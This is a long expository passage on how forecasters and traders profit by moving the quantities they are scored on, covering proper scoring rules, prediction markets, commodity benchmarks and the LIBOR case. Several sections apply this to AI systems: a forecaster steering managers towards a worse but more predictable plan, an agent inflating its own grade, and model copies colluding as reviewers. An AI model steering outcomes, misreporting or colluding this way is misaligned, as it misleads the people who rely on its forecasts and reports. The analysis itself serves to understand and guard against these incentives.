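The worked examples use one scoring rule and simple responses, but Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no scoring rule makes honesty optimal in general. For any strictly proper rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a response whose only fixed point is that probability, yet a different report earns the highest expected score. In their construction, the outcome's probability always moves by less than the forecast does, so the result doesn't depend on readers reacting strongly.

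These cases are not rare exceptions either. Let *G*(*p*) be the expected score of an honest forecast when the event has probability *p*. For the Brier score, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, *G*(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*). When the forecast changes the probability, the expected score rises or falls with the forecast at the rate

$$G''(p)\,\big(f(p)-p\big) + f'(p)\,G'(p)$$

where *G*′ is the slope of *G* and *G*″ measures how sharply it curves. The first term pulls the report towards the truth, and the second is the reward for steering. At a fixed point, f(*p*) equals *p* and the first term disappears. The second remains unless the forecast has no effect there or *G* happens to be flat, which for the Brier score occurs only at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that an optimal report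 strictly between 0 and 1 is a fixed point is zero.

The same formula limits how wrong the report can be. For a single probability, their bound is

$$|p-f(p)| \le \frac{|f'(p)|\;|G'(p)|}{G''(p)}$$

The first factor in the numerator is the forecaster's influence, measured by how far the event's probability moves for each point of change in the forecast. The second is the gain from making the event more predictable. The denominator is the curvature, which measures how severely the scoring rule penalizes a misreport. In the release example, the error is 0.4 × 0.6 / 2 = 0.12, the gap between the reported 80% and the actual 68%. Under the Brier score, the error is at most half the forecaster's influence.

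A small error in this sense can still leave the report far from the accurate forecast. The distance is at most the error divided by one minus the slope, which in the release example is 0.12/0.6, or 20 points. As the slope approaches 1, this limit becomes too large to be useful. In an illustration by Oesterheld and colleagues, the event has an 80% chance after any forecast of 80% or more, and below that the chance falls by 0.97 points for each point the forecast falls. The only fixed point is 80%, but the best report under the Brier score is 0%, which lowers the actual chance to 2.4%. That report is off by only 2.4 points, but it makes the event far less likely than it would have been after an accurate forecast.

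For events with two outcomes, a principal who knows a limit on the slope of the response can make the error as small as desired by choosing a rule whose curvature is large compared with its own slope everywhere. An exponential rule, with *G*(*p*) proportional to *e*^(*Kp*), has *G*′/*G*″ = 1/*K*, so the error is at most the slope of the response divided by *K*. To keep the error within one percentage point in the release example, *K* must be 40.

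This makes the rewards extremely uneven. With *K* = 40, a small misreport near two thirds lowers the forecaster's expected reward about 790 times as much as the same misreport near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy at one probability and a few cents at another. They expect that an AI trained this way might learn to predict well only where the rewards are large. They also prove that every rule that keeps the error this small has the same defect. The exponential rule also still favours the highest fixed point, so if the newspaper used it to score forecasts of a bank run, the AI would aim for about 90%.

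Even this solution is unavailable with three or more outcomes. The possible forecasts for three outcomes form a triangle, and *G* is a bowl-shaped surface above it. To keep errors small in the same way, the surface would have to curve sharply, relative to its slope, in every direction, including along its contour lines. The contours would then have to be tightly curved everywhere, but some must stretch across much of the triangle, and a long contour can't stay tightly curved. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for three outcomes, no proper rule can bring the worst-case error below a certain level, which shrinks only in proportion to the forecaster's influence.

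They also simulated the size of the errors under the Brier score. With two outcomes and linear responses, the largest error matched the theoretical limit for slopes up to one half. For steeper slopes it fell, because the report can't exceed 100% while the actual chance keeps rising toward it, as in the last row of the table. With five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random linear responses and solved 948 of them. The average error, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors in the five probabilities, was 0.100, and a quarter of the cases had errors above 0.138. These random responses often gave the forecaster great influence, so the averages are a poor guide to the error in a forecast that few people read.

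### When the forecast decides what people do

Separate forecasts for each policy can be accurate even in the Covid example, because the forecast has no further effect once the government has chosen a policy. Boeken and colleagues use an example adapted from earlier work on decision markets to show that a proper scoring rule still fails to reward honesty in such forecasts.

Suppose the managers can either cut a feature, which gives a 50% chance of shipping on time, or keep it, which gives a 25% chance. They ask the agent for both forecasts and choose the plan with the higher one. If the agent is honest, they cut the feature, and its expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If it says 20% for cutting the feature and 25% for keeping it, they keep it, and the expected penalty falls to 0.19. The agent gets a lower penalty when it steers them to the worse plan because that plan's outcome is easier to predict.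 Its forecast for the chosen plan is accurate, and its false forecast for the other plan is never tested because the managers don't carry that plan out.

Boeken and colleagues also prove a more general result, in which the false forecast concerns the plan that people do choose. Suppose now that cutting the feature gives a 50% chance and keeping it gives 10%. The managers keep it only if the agent's forecast for keeping it is exactly 20%, and cut it otherwise. An honest agent leads them to cut the feature and expects a penalty of 0.25. An agent that falsely says 20% leads them to keep it and expects a penalty of only 0.10. The same construction works against any ordinary scoring rule, such as the Brier score, under which a slightly wrong forecast of an easily predicted event can score better than an honest forecast of a less predictable one. It works even if the managers choose partly at random,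 so that each plan always has some chance of going ahead.

No real managers behave like this, so the theorem describes the worst case. It shows that a scoring rule can't guarantee honesty without some assumption about how people will use the forecast. If the principal can commit to a known way of choosing, a scoring rule can elicit honest forecasts in some cases, and several of the fixes discussed later depend on this.

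### Traders who decide the outcome

A market can pay several people for their forecasts at once. Chakraborty and Das's *Trading On A Rigged Game* gives a fuller account of the model with Alice and Bob, whose votes decide the value of the contract they trade. Each has private evidence about which vote is right. The contract is worth 1 if both vote yes, 0 if both vote no, and 0.5 if they disagree.

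Alice and Bob trade with an automated dealer that uses a scoring rule. The dealer pays each trader according to how much their price improves on the previous price's score. Suppose the starting price is 0.5 and the rule is quadratic. If Alice moves the price to *a* and the contract turns out to be worth *v*, she earns (*v* − 0.5)² − (*v* − *a*)². If Bob then moves it to *b*, he earns (*v* − *a*)² − (*v* − *b*)².

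Once Alice has raised the price to some *a* above 0.5, Bob knows that she will vote yes. His own vote then decides whether the contract is worth 1 or 0.5, so he can choose the value and trade to that price. Voting yes earns him (1 − *a*)², and voting no earns him (*a* − 0.5)². He votes yes if *a* is below 0.75 and no if it is above. For prices below 0.5, the threshold is 0.25. Chakraborty and Das find thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 for the logarithmic rule.

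If Alice moves the price to 0.9, Bob votes no, the contract is worth 0.5, and she loses 0.16. If she stops at 0.75, he is willing to vote yes, which makes the contract worth 1. She then earns 0.1875 and he earns 0.0625. Together they take the most the dealer can lose, and Alice gets three quarters of it. They can arrange this without speaking, because Bob can decide how to vote from the price alone.

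Bob's private evidence has had no effect on his trade or his vote, and Alice's matters only because it helps her guess how Bob would vote if he didn't trade. The final price matches the contract's value of 1, so the market looks perfect, but a manager reading the price would learn what the two had decided to do and almost nothing about whether that decision was right.

Collusion becomes less attractive to Alice if Bob may stay out of the market and vote honestly, because she then has to predict his vote. Her price becomes an honest estimate of the contract's value only if he is very likely to stay out. In one example with the quadratic rule, Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's evidence favours yes, and the collusive result persists until the chance that he stays out exceeds about 95%. The model deliberately takes a severe case, in which two people control the whole outcome. Chakraborty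 and Das expect manipulation to be weak where each trader has only a small effect on the outcome, as in a large election.

Traders can also try to move the outcome in opposite directions. In *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007) model a market in which employees bet on whether their company will complete a project by a deadline. Each employee can make an effort to raise or lower the chance of success. Optimists bet on success and then help the project, while pessimists bet on failure and then hinder it. Much of this effort cancels out, so the company pays for work and sabotage that leave the chance of success roughly unchanged.

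The opposing incentives seldom cancel completely. In the example with two equally cautious traders, the net effect is to help projects whose market probability of success is below 50% and hinder those above 50%. The same effort changes a probability more when it is near 50% than when it is near 0 or 1, so the trader whose own estimate is closer to 50% gains more from influencing the outcome. On balance, the two traders push the probability towards 50%, whereas a single forecaster paid by the Brier score pushes it away from 50%. The model leaves out attempts to manipulate the market price.

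Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) note that a company's internal prediction market on a product release may encourage sabotage, and they study ways of paying for forecasts that never reward actions harmful to whoever is paying. With *n* forecasters, this protection may in the worst case require paying around *n* times as much.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2010), in *Corporate prediction markets*, examined markets at Google, Ford and a basic materials company, and found them relatively efficient even though they had few traders and some of these might have had ulterior motives. This is good evidence that the prices were useful forecasts, but it can't rule out that traders influenced some of the outcomes, because prices can also be accurate when traders fix the result.

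### Does the system actually maximise its score?

All these results assume that the forecaster chooses the forecast with the best expected score, taking into account the forecast's own effects. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a plain-language account of the work by Oesterheld and colleagues, describes this assumption as the AI being "inner aligned" to the scoring rule, meaning that it pursues the score it was trained on. A system trained with a proper scoring rule may not pursue that score.

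Training can work against steering. In the release example, repeated retraining would lower a forecast of 80% to 68%, then to about 63%, and eventually to the accurate 60%. Each round fits the forecast to past outcomes, so it never includes the steering term *f*′(*p*)*G*′(*p*). Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods of this kind end at or near fixed points. They also find that a prediction market settles near a fixed point if every trader is small. None of these methods selects a fixed point because that point scores well.

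The incentive returns if training compares whole episodes, including what happened after the forecast. Suppose a developer tries one forecaster that predicts 60% and another that predicts 80% in different offices, then keeps whichever has the lower average penalty. With enough data, the developer will keep the 80% one. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that has led to high reward, can make the same comparison automatically.

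Learning to steer through forecasts takes a lot of data. The 80% forecaster's advantage is only 0.008 per forecast, and individual penalties vary far more than that. If the outcomes are independent, each forecaster would need about 5,500 forecasts before the expected difference was twice its standard error. Acting to raise the chance of release from 60% to 90% gains 0.15 per forecast, so about a dozen forecasts with the action and a dozen without it would be enough. Trial and error is therefore much more likely to teach an agent to steer through its actions than through its forecasts, at least when readers respond to forecasts as mildly as these managers do.

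A system that understands its scoring rule and can predict how people will respond to its forecasts can work out which forecast will score best without trial and error. Whether current systems do this is a question for the experiments described later, because using a proper scoring rule doesn't rule it out.

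## Holding a position in a number one can move

A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy has a reason to want the event to be predictable, whichever way it goes, but holding a position adds a reason to prefer one outcome. A contract that pays more when wheat is expensive gives its holder a reason to raise the price of wheat, even if nobody asks the holder for a forecast. How much the holder will do to raise it depends on the size of the position, how easily the price moves and what it costs to move it.

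### Buying to lift a price

The baker's contract in the earlier example paid according to a published price of wheat. Suppose wheat is worth $200 a tonne and a dealer holds 10,000 contracts, each paying her the published price of one tonne. The publisher computes that price from trades on settlement day. Every tonne the dealer buys that day raises the price by a tenth of a cent, and she pays the final price for all of them.

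If she buys *z* tonnes, the price rises by 0.001*z* dollars. Her contracts gain that amount 10,000 times over, and she overpays by the same amount on each of the *z* tonnes. Her profit in dollars is therefore

$$0.001z\,(10{,}000 - z)$$

Her net gain is zero if she buys nothing or 10,000 tonnes, and it is largest if she buys 5,000. Buying 5,000 tonnes raises the price by $5, so her contracts gain $50,000. She overpays $25,000 for the wheat and keeps the remaining $25,000.

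In general, if she holds *c* contracts and each unit bought raises the price by λ, her profit is λ*z*(*c* − *z*). The best purchase is *c*/2, and it earns

$$\frac{\lambda c^2}{4}$$

Profit grows with the square of the position because a larger position makes each dollar added to the price worth more and justifies raising the price further. With 20,000 contracts, the dealer would earn $100,000. A fixed cost, such as the risk of a fine, therefore deters small holders much more than large ones. If she expects that risk to cost her $5,000 on average, buying to lift the price loses money when she holds fewer than about 4,500 contracts and becomes more profitable as her position grows beyond that.

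The example so far assumes that storage is free. If storage instead costs her 0.001*z*² dollars, because each extra tonne is harder to find room for, her best purchase falls to 2,500 tonnes and her profit to $12,500. The profit still grows with the square of the position.

The number of people holding the contracts also matters. If ten dealers held 1,000 each and decided separately, with no storage costs, they would buy about 909 tonnes between them and raise the price by only 91 cents, because each would pay for her own wheat while nine tenths of the gain on the contracts went to the others. If the ten agreed to act together, they would buy 5,000 tonnes, as a single dealer holding all the contracts would.

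The zero at 10,000 tonnes is less obvious but has caused some argument. A dealer who buys one tonne for every contract has no interest in the price, because a higher price raises her wheat bill by as much as it raises the value of her contracts. She has exchanged her contracts for wheat. Kyle (2007), in *Cash Settlement, Price Manipulation, and the Modigliani-Miller Theorem*, argues that contracts settled in cash and contracts settled by delivery are equivalent if traders can always buy and sell at exactly the settlement price. Kyle thinks economists and regulators have mistaken some harmless trades of this kind for manipulation. (Kyle worked as an expert witness for a defendant in one such case.) So heavy buying by a contract holder on settlement day doesn't by itself show that she wanted a higher price.

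### Why the price moves at all

If everyone knew that wheat was worth $200 and could store it freely, other dealers would sell as soon as the price rose above $200, so it would hardly rise. *Future Manipulation With "Cash Settlement"* (Kumar and Seppi, 1990) models a market in which some traders know more than others about what the good is worth. A large purchase might come from someone who has heard about a bad harvest, so the price rises even when the buyer has no such information.

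In Kumar and Seppi's two-period model, an uninformed trader first takes a position in futures (standard contracts on a price at a later date), then trades the good itself to move the price used to settle them. Kumar and Seppi show that the trader profits from this on average. Cash settlement doesn't prevent this kind of manipulation, though it does prevent an older one called a *corner*, in which a trader buys up so much of a good that people who owe delivery have to pay whatever she asks. As more traders try the strategy, their profits shrink to zero, but their trading still affects liquidity, which is how easily people can trade without moving the price.

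Requiring delivery isn't a general solution either. Pirrong (2001), in *Manipulation of Cash-Settled Futures Contracts*, shows that for any cash-settled contract, one can design a delivery contract that is harder for a large buyer to corner but easier for a large seller to manipulate.

Unlike the developers who bet on their own software release, Kumar and Seppi's manipulator has influence but no inside knowledge, so the market would lose no information by excluding her.

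### A settlement price set by auction

Zhang (2021), in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*, models the traders who can both hold contracts and buy the underlying good, and works out how much each of them will distort the price. There are *n* of them, all alike, along with a much larger hedger that cannot trade the good strategically. An airline that needs a fixed amount of fuel is an example of such a hedger. Events happen in this order:

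1. Each trader learns how much she stands to gain or lose from changes in the good's value, ψ.
2. The traders and the hedger buy or sell contracts to insure themselves against those changes.
3. Everyone learns ψ.
4. The traders bid for the good in an auction, where all trades take place at one price, *p*.
5. Each contract pays *p*.

A trader who buys *z* units gets a benefit of ψ*z* − *z*²/2κ before paying for them, where κ is her storage capacity. If κ is 1,000, the thousandth unit is worth $1 less to her than the first, because she is running out of room or money to hold it. If traders ignored their effect on the price, each would bid for κ(ψ − *p*) units. The auction would then clear at *p* = ψ with nobody buying anything, and the contracts would insure everyone perfectly.

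But traders know that they affect the price. If buying one more unit raises it by λ, a trader with *c* contracts pays λ more on each of the *z* units she buys and collects λ more on each contract. She should keep buying until the value of the last unit, ψ − *z*/κ, has fallen to *p* + λ(*z* − *c*). The size of λ depends on how readily the other traders sell when the price goes up. When all of them follow the same reasoning, λ works out as 1/((*n* − 2)κ), and each trader bids for

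$$z(p) = \frac{c}{n-1} \;-\; \frac{n-2}{n-1}\,\kappa\,(p-\psi)$$

The term with κ is the bid of a trader with no contracts. It is smaller than κ(ψ − *p*) because she holds back to avoid moving the price against herself, as large traders do in any market with few competitors. The term *c*/(*n* − 1) is the extra amount she bids for because she holds contracts, even though the contracts don't make the good more useful to her. Zhang defines this term as manipulation.

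Zhang's definition is meant to fix a legal problem. American law forbids manipulation without defining it, and regulators usually try to prove that a trader intended to move the price. But large traders always know that their trades move prices, and managing that effect is part of their job. A rule against knowingly moving prices would catch much ordinary trading, whereas this definition covers only the part that comes from the contracts.

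Suppose there are five gas traders, each with a κ of 1,000, and only one of them holds contracts, 10,000 of them. At any given price, she bids for 2,500 more units than she otherwise would. The auction clears at 67 cents above the gas's value, and each of the other four traders sells her 500 units, so she ends up with 2,000. Her contracts gain $6,667, but she overpays $1,333 for the gas and holding it costs her $2,000, which leaves her a net gain of $3,333. The other traders profit by selling at the high price, and their selling limits the rise, but they can't absorb her whole purchase cheaply enough to stop her.

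| Market | Extra units she bids for | Error in the price |
|---|---|---|
| Five traders, 10,000 contracts | 2,500 | $0.67 |
| Same, with 20,000 contracts | 5,000 | $1.33 |
| Same as the first, with each trader's storage doubled | 2,500 | $0.33 |
| Eleven traders with the same total storage as the first five | 1,000 | $0.22 |

More storage and more competition both make the price more accurate. Doubling everyone's storage halves the error in the price, but the trader still buys 2,000 units that nobody needed to move. More competition also reduces her extra bid, so less gas ends up in the wrong place. Zhang concludes that blocking mergers between traders, or splitting up large traders, could reduce manipulation even if total storage stayed the same.

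In the full model, every trader has a position. Some gain from high prices and others from low ones, and nobody knows what the others hold. Their pushes partly cancel, and what remains is random noise in the settlement price. If the positions are independent and each has variance σ², the variance of the noise is

$$\mathrm{Var}(p-\psi) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n(n-2)^2\kappa^2}$$

The settlement price is typically wrong by about $1.49 when there are five traders, κ is 1,000 and a typical position is 10,000 contracts. With eleven traders and the same total storage and typical position size, the typical error falls to about 74 cents, even though there are more than twice as many positions.

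### Large contracts on a small market

The Houston Ship Channel is a natural gas trading point in Texas, and its price benchmark is used to settle a large futures market. Zhang reports that the benchmark is based on about 1.4 million units of gas traded in a week (a unit is a million British thermal units, a measure of energy), while open contracts for many delivery months cover more than 75 million units, more than 50 times as much. The true ratio may be higher because, according to an earlier version of the paper (Zhang 2018), 1.4 million is an upper bound. It assumes five days of trading at 280,000 units a day, the top of a range that starts at 50,000.

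The 2018 version includes a hypothetical trade at Houston that shows why the mismatch matters. A trader has contracts on 10 million units of gas when the price is $3 a unit. She buys 2 million units, which raises the benchmark to $5 and adds $20 million to the value of her contracts. Even if she paid $5 for every unit and then threw all the gas away, she would have spent only $10 million.

Such mismatches are common. According to Zhang, the benchmark for Brent crude oil was based on about 75 million barrels a month, while open contracts for some months covered more than 200 million. The benchmark for young cattle in the United States was based on 10 to 20 million pounds a week, while open contracts covered more than 500 million. People who want to bet on a price or insure against changes in it usually prefer a contract to the commodity, which they would have to transport, store or feed. They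 also tend to trade the same few contracts. For example, a gas company in Texas may use contracts on Louisiana gas because they are easier to trade and the two prices move together.

These markets work partly because a trader with surplus gas to sell puts most of it into her bid, whereas her contracts affect the bid by only one part in *n* − 1, where *n* is the number of traders. In a version of the model where traders also start with unequal stocks of the good, contracts add as much noise to the price as stocks do only when typical contract positions are *n* − 2 times as large as typical stocks. With 12 equal traders, contract positions would have to be ten times as large.

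Few real markets have traders of equal size. Zhang shows that in a fairly competitive market, a trader with 10% of the storage capacity raises her bid by about 10% of her contract position. The 2018 version of the paper estimates that the largest trader's share ranged from about a tenth to a third across American contract markets. If the share is a tenth, contracts can be about ten times the size of the underlying trade before the benchmark is badly distorted, but if it is a third, that distortion may start when the two are not far apart in size.

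### Buying too much insurance

A trader who will later move the settlement price has to decide beforehand how many contracts to hold. Suppose she has to buy 100 units of gas later, so each dollar increase in the price will cost her $100. Holding 100 contracts would fully insure her. Noise from the other traders makes the contracts worse insurance, which is a reason to hold fewer, but she may also want more because she expects to profit from pushing the price in her favour.

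If the second reason is stronger, she *over-hedges*, buying more contracts than she needs to insure her risk. In one of Zhang's examples, with three traders, the formulas give about 131 contracts for every 100 units of risk. She buys the extra 31 as a bet on the price, because she can influence the result. In some cases over-hedging grows without limit as the market's features change, but the trader's position never becomes infinite because her own risk grows too.

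Each trader's manipulation can also hurt the others enough to leave everyone worse off. In an example with five traders and very little storage, the noise from manipulation has about three times the variance of the risk that people wanted to insure against. Each trader makes money on average by pushing the price towards her own position, but the noise from the other four harms her more than this gain helps her. The hedger, who can't manipulate in return, always loses. All of them would be better off if nobody manipulated, but a trader who stopped alone would give up her own gains and still suffer from the others' noise.

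This doesn't always happen. In the three-trader example, the traders as a group gain from manipulation at the hedger's expense, though they would gain more if they could all agree to hold smaller positions. In another example, the traders would prefer larger positions, because each profits by trading against the others' distorted bids. A limit on positions, an oversight tool discussed later, would help everyone in the first two examples but hurt the traders in the last.

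### Does competition remove the problem?

Some economists and lawyers doubt that regulators need to worry about manipulation. Thomas Hieronymus argued in 1977 that competition would eliminate manipulation of contract markets. In 1991, Daniel Fischel and David Ross argued that the law should not prohibit any actual trade as manipulative, whatever the trader's intent, partly because competition was likely to deter manipulation anyway.

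Zhang's model supports them up to a point, since the distortion disappears as the number of traders grows. The distortion would also be small in London's gold market, where dealers set a benchmark price in auctions held twice a day. Zhang used the dealers' bids to estimate how they would behave if they held large contract positions. Even with contracts five to ten times the amount of gold traded in an auction, manipulation would add only 4 to 15% to the variance of price changes between auctions. For the VIX, an index of how much investors expect American share prices to move, the same approach predicts noise about 22 times as large as the true changes in the index, so the argument from competition fails badly there.

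There also has to be competition in the market that determines the settlement price. A thousand firms may trade a contract, but its settlement price depends on the few that trade the underlying good on the day the price is set. *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* (2021) points out that a firm with a small market share can move an index considerably if it times its trades well and is willing to lose money on them. An ordinary monopolist needs a large share because it wants to profit from the sales themselves.

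*High Frequency Manipulation at Futures Expiry* (Agarwalla, Jacob and Varma, 2014) notes that manipulation has been found even in some of the world's largest and most liquid futures markets. Competition among traders of the underlying good protects a benchmark, but someone has to check that there is enough competition.

### Can manipulators make a market more accurate?

A more surprising objection is that manipulators can improve a market's forecasts. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a trader who wants a prediction market's price to be near some target, perhaps to influence a decision that depends on it. Other traders don't know the exact target, but if they expect the manipulator to favour a high price, they allow for that, so the average target has no effect on prices.

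Nobody can foresee the rest of the manipulator's trading. These trades are unrelated to the truth, so people with good information can profit by betting against them. The more uncertain the manipulator's target is, the more they can expect to earn, which gives more people a reason to become informed. As a result, the price can be more accurate on average than it would be without the manipulator. *Rah Price Manipulators*, a blog post defending the result, adds that a purchase can still push the price up when others suspect that the buyer knows something. The result concerns average accuracy when traders know that manipulators may be present, and according to the post, it is not guaranteed.

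Several laboratory experiments agreed with the theory, but the manipulators in them lost their own money when they traded at bad prices. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, removed that cost. They told their manipulators the true value of the asset, gave them plenty of cash, and paid them only according to how much money outside forecasters watching the market bet on the wrong answer. The manipulators misled the forecasters and stopped prices from reflecting what traders knew, though offers to buy and sell that nobody had yet accepted remained informative. The experiment deliberately favoured the manipulators and had only one session of each kind, so it is better evidence that manipulation can succeed than of how often it does.

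Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a larger test on Manifold, a website where anyone can open a prediction market. They randomly assigned each of 817 markets to one of three groups. In the first group they bet yes until the price rose by five percentage points, in the second they bet no until it fell by five, and in the third they placed no bets. The bets carried no information, so their effect should soon have vanished in a perfectly efficient market.

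The gap between the "yes" and "no" markets began at 10 points and was still about 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders. They also seemed to recover faster when another forecasting site, Metaculus, had the same question. In those markets, 47% of the change disappeared within a week, compared with 23% in the others. An outside estimate gives traders something to rely on besides the price. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, a price never recovers if traders adopt it as their own belief.

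Traders may not have been trying hard, since Manifold's currency at the time could be donated to charity but not turned back into cash. The researchers repeated the test in 110 markets that used a currency exchangeable for dollars, this time moving prices by four points. The bets cost an average of about $16. Prices seemed to recover faster than before, but the gap remained after six days.

These results are evidence against the common view that other traders quickly undo any manipulation. They are weaker evidence against Hanson and Oprea, who compare markets that may contain manipulators with markets that don't, because Rasooly and Rozzi measured only how long a push lasted. They did not test whether the possibility of such pushes draws in better-informed traders over the years, and a market could in principle have both lasting errors and better average accuracy.

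Both results are about manipulating the price, which Ottaviani and Sørensen treat as a separate problem from manipulating the outcome. Pushing up the price of a contract on the June release doesn't change how likely the release is. On 30 June the contract pays according to what happened, and on average the manipulator loses money to better-informed traders. In Hanson and Oprea's model, that loss attracts informed traders.

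A developer who bets against the release and then breaks a module, as in the earlier example, takes money from well-informed colleagues instead. If other traders learn of the sabotage, they will push the price *towards* the outcome that the developer has arranged. Adding informed traders doesn't help here because the developer has changed the outcome they are trying to predict.

The gas benchmark shares features of both. Traders who know what gas is worth can sell when the price is inflated, as the other four did in the auction example, and their selling limits the error. But the contracts pay out on the benchmark even if it is wrong, and there is no later event that would reveal the proper price of gas and reverse the payouts.

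### An AI system with a stake in one direction

An AI agent that trades for a company could hold real contracts, and the calculations above would apply to it much as they do to a human trader. For an agent that grades work or reports on a project, the calculations are only an analogy, but their main quantities have rough counterparts in the agent's situation.

| In the market | In an AI system |
|---|---|
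| Number of contracts | Reward gained for each point on the settled quantity |
| Price change per unit bought | Points the settled quantity moves for a given action or misreport |
| Overpayment and storage | Effort, risk of being caught and other reward given up |
| Number of competing traders | Number of independent graders, tests or reports |

Suppose a company scores each product by averaging the grades of several reviewers, one of which is the agent that wrote the code. The agent gains 2 units of reward for each point on the average. It loses 0.05*d*² units for exaggerating by *d* points, because larger exaggerations are easier to catch. If the agent is the only reviewer, it does best by exaggerating by 20 points, for a net gain of 20 units. If it is one of five and the other four are honest, each point it adds raises the average by only a fifth of a point. It then does best by exaggerating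 by 4 points, which raises the average by 0.8 points and gives it a net gain of 0.8 units. Using five reviewers instead of one therefore reduces the error in the average by a factor of 25. Doubling the agent's stake to 4 units per point would double the error and quadruple its net gain, just as a larger position did for the wheat dealer.

The benefit depends on the reviewers being independent. If all five are copies of the same model, and each one's training reward depends on what all of them gain, each may exaggerate by 20 points and the average will be as wrong as with one reviewer. Zhang leaves collusion to future work but notes that traders who coordinated would manipulate more for each contract they held. Copies of a model may behave alike without communicating, whereas human traders have to find each other and agree, at some legal risk.

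The analogy has other limits. The models assume that a trader knows her position, can estimate her effect on the price and chooses the most profitable trade. As with scoring rules, a trained system may not calculate this way. In software, the result that determines the payoff is also often just a pass or a fail. If the pass mark is 80, an agent has a strong reason to add two points to a score of 79 but no reason to add them to a score of 60, whereas the wheat dealer gains from every cent. And in a market, traders who sell at an inflated price profit at the manipulator's expense, but nobody earns anything by correcting an inflated grade unless the company pays for it.

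The analogy may be weakest in how hard it is to move the number further. The wheat dealer has to buy more wheat to push the price further, so at some point it stops being worthwhile. An agent can write 90 as easily as 70, so unless someone is likely to notice the difference, even a tiny stake gives it reason to exaggerate all the way to the top of the scale. Zhang warns that the model does not fully cover benchmarks built from what participants say about their own trades or borrowing costs, because a participant can move those benchmarks by lying.

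## False reports: the LIBOR case

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was a benchmark that was supposed to measure what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Banks' own answers determined the rate, so a bank could move it by giving a different answer. Contracts worldwide used LIBOR to set interest payments. According to the UK Supreme Court's *R v Hayes; R v Palombo* (2025), a judgment on the convictions of two traders, an official review in 2012 put the value of those contracts at well over $300 trillion. The banks that supplied the answers held many of the contracts themselves.

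### The question and the average

The British Bankers' Association, a trade association, ran LIBOR. Every working day it asked a panel of banks at what rate each could borrow by asking for and accepting an offer of a "reasonable market size" from other banks just before 11 a.m. The question covered 10 currencies and 15 loan lengths, from overnight to a year. The dollar panel had 16 banks.

The bank had usually not taken out such a loan that morning, so the employee who answered (the *submitter*) had to estimate. The association deliberately left "reasonable market size" undefined, and a larger loan could cost more than a smaller one. The evidence in *United States v. Connolly* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, 2022) included an account of how Deutsche Bank chose its numbers. Its main dollar submitter, James King, kept a spreadsheet that took in market prices. He adjusted it by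 hand and also talked to five brokers. On a given day he might use the spreadsheet's number, a broker's number, or one in between. During the financial crisis, lending for longer than overnight almost stopped, so submitters had even less information to base their estimates on.

LIBOR was more like a grade than a forecast. The question concerned a loan that nobody had made, so no later event could show that an answer was wrong.

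To compute the dollar rate, the association's agent dropped the four highest and four lowest submissions and averaged the other eight. Bankers measure small changes in interest rates in *basis points*, or hundredths of a percentage point. If a bank in the middle eight raises its submission by 4 basis points and stays in the middle eight, LIBOR rises by 4/8, or 0.5 basis points. For a trader who is due to receive LIBOR on $10 billion for three months, that is worth

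$$0.00005 \times \$10{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = \$125{,}000$$

The known attempts to move LIBOR were often smaller. In November 2005, a Deutsche Bank manager in New York, Matthew Connolly, told the bank's London submitters that his traders were due to receive one-month LIBOR on about $15 billion and would prefer it higher. The bank submitted 4.295% instead of 4.29%. The other seven banks in the middle eight submitted 4.29%, so LIBOR was 4.29063%. On $15 billion for a month, the increase was worth about $7,800.

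Dropping the extremes limits how far one bank can move LIBOR. Suppose the 16 banks' honest answers run from 5.01% to 5.16% in steps of one basis point, so that LIBOR is 5.085%. The table shows what happens if the lowest banks report 6% instead.

| Banks reporting 6% | LIBOR | Change in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.085% | 0 |
| 1 | 5.095% | 1 |
| 2 | 5.105% | 2 |
| 4 | 5.125% | 4 |
| 5 | 5.239% | 15.4 |

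A single bank's false answer moves the rate by one basis point, compared with about six if the association had averaged all 16 answers. The false answer drops out, but it pushes another bank's high answer down into the middle eight. Raising the false answer further, to 7% or even 70%, would make no difference. The same is true for up to four banks acting together, although each one adds to the effect. With five, one of the false answers has to land in the middle eight, so a higher answer can raise LIBOR further. If all five reported 7% instead of 6%, LIBOR would rise by another 12.5 basis points.

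Trimming does not protect against small lies, and can make them more effective. If a bank exaggerates its submission by 4 points and stays within the middle eight, LIBOR moves by 0.5 points. The same exaggeration would move a plain average of all 16 submissions by only 0.25 points.

### Traders with positions

In June 2012, Barclays settled with American regulators and the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator. The Authority's *Final Notice* (2012) describes how the bank's derivatives traders asked its submitters for numbers that would suit their positions. Between January 2005 and June 2009, they made at least 173 requests for dollar LIBOR, 58 for EURIBOR (a similar benchmark for the euro) and 26 for yen LIBOR. They did this openly, and at least one trader would shout across the desk to check that nobody wanted the rate to go the other way. Another put reminders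 in his calendar.

On Friday 10 March 2006, two traders asked for a low three-month dollar rate the following Monday, when it would settle many futures contracts. One said the desk had about 80 billion in contracts that depended on the rate. If those were dollars and each contract covered three months, a change of one basis point in the rate was worth $2 million. On the Monday, the submitter wrote, "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting". If his submission stayed among the middle eight that were averaged, lowering it by one basis point was worth about $250,000.

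The traders understood how the trimming worked. The one with 80 billion at stake said he would like Barclays to be "kicked out" of the average, which meant submitting a number low enough to be among the four discarded at the bottom. As in the table, this would bring another bank's lower number into the calculation. The other trader had expressed the same wish a month earlier, when he wanted high rates.

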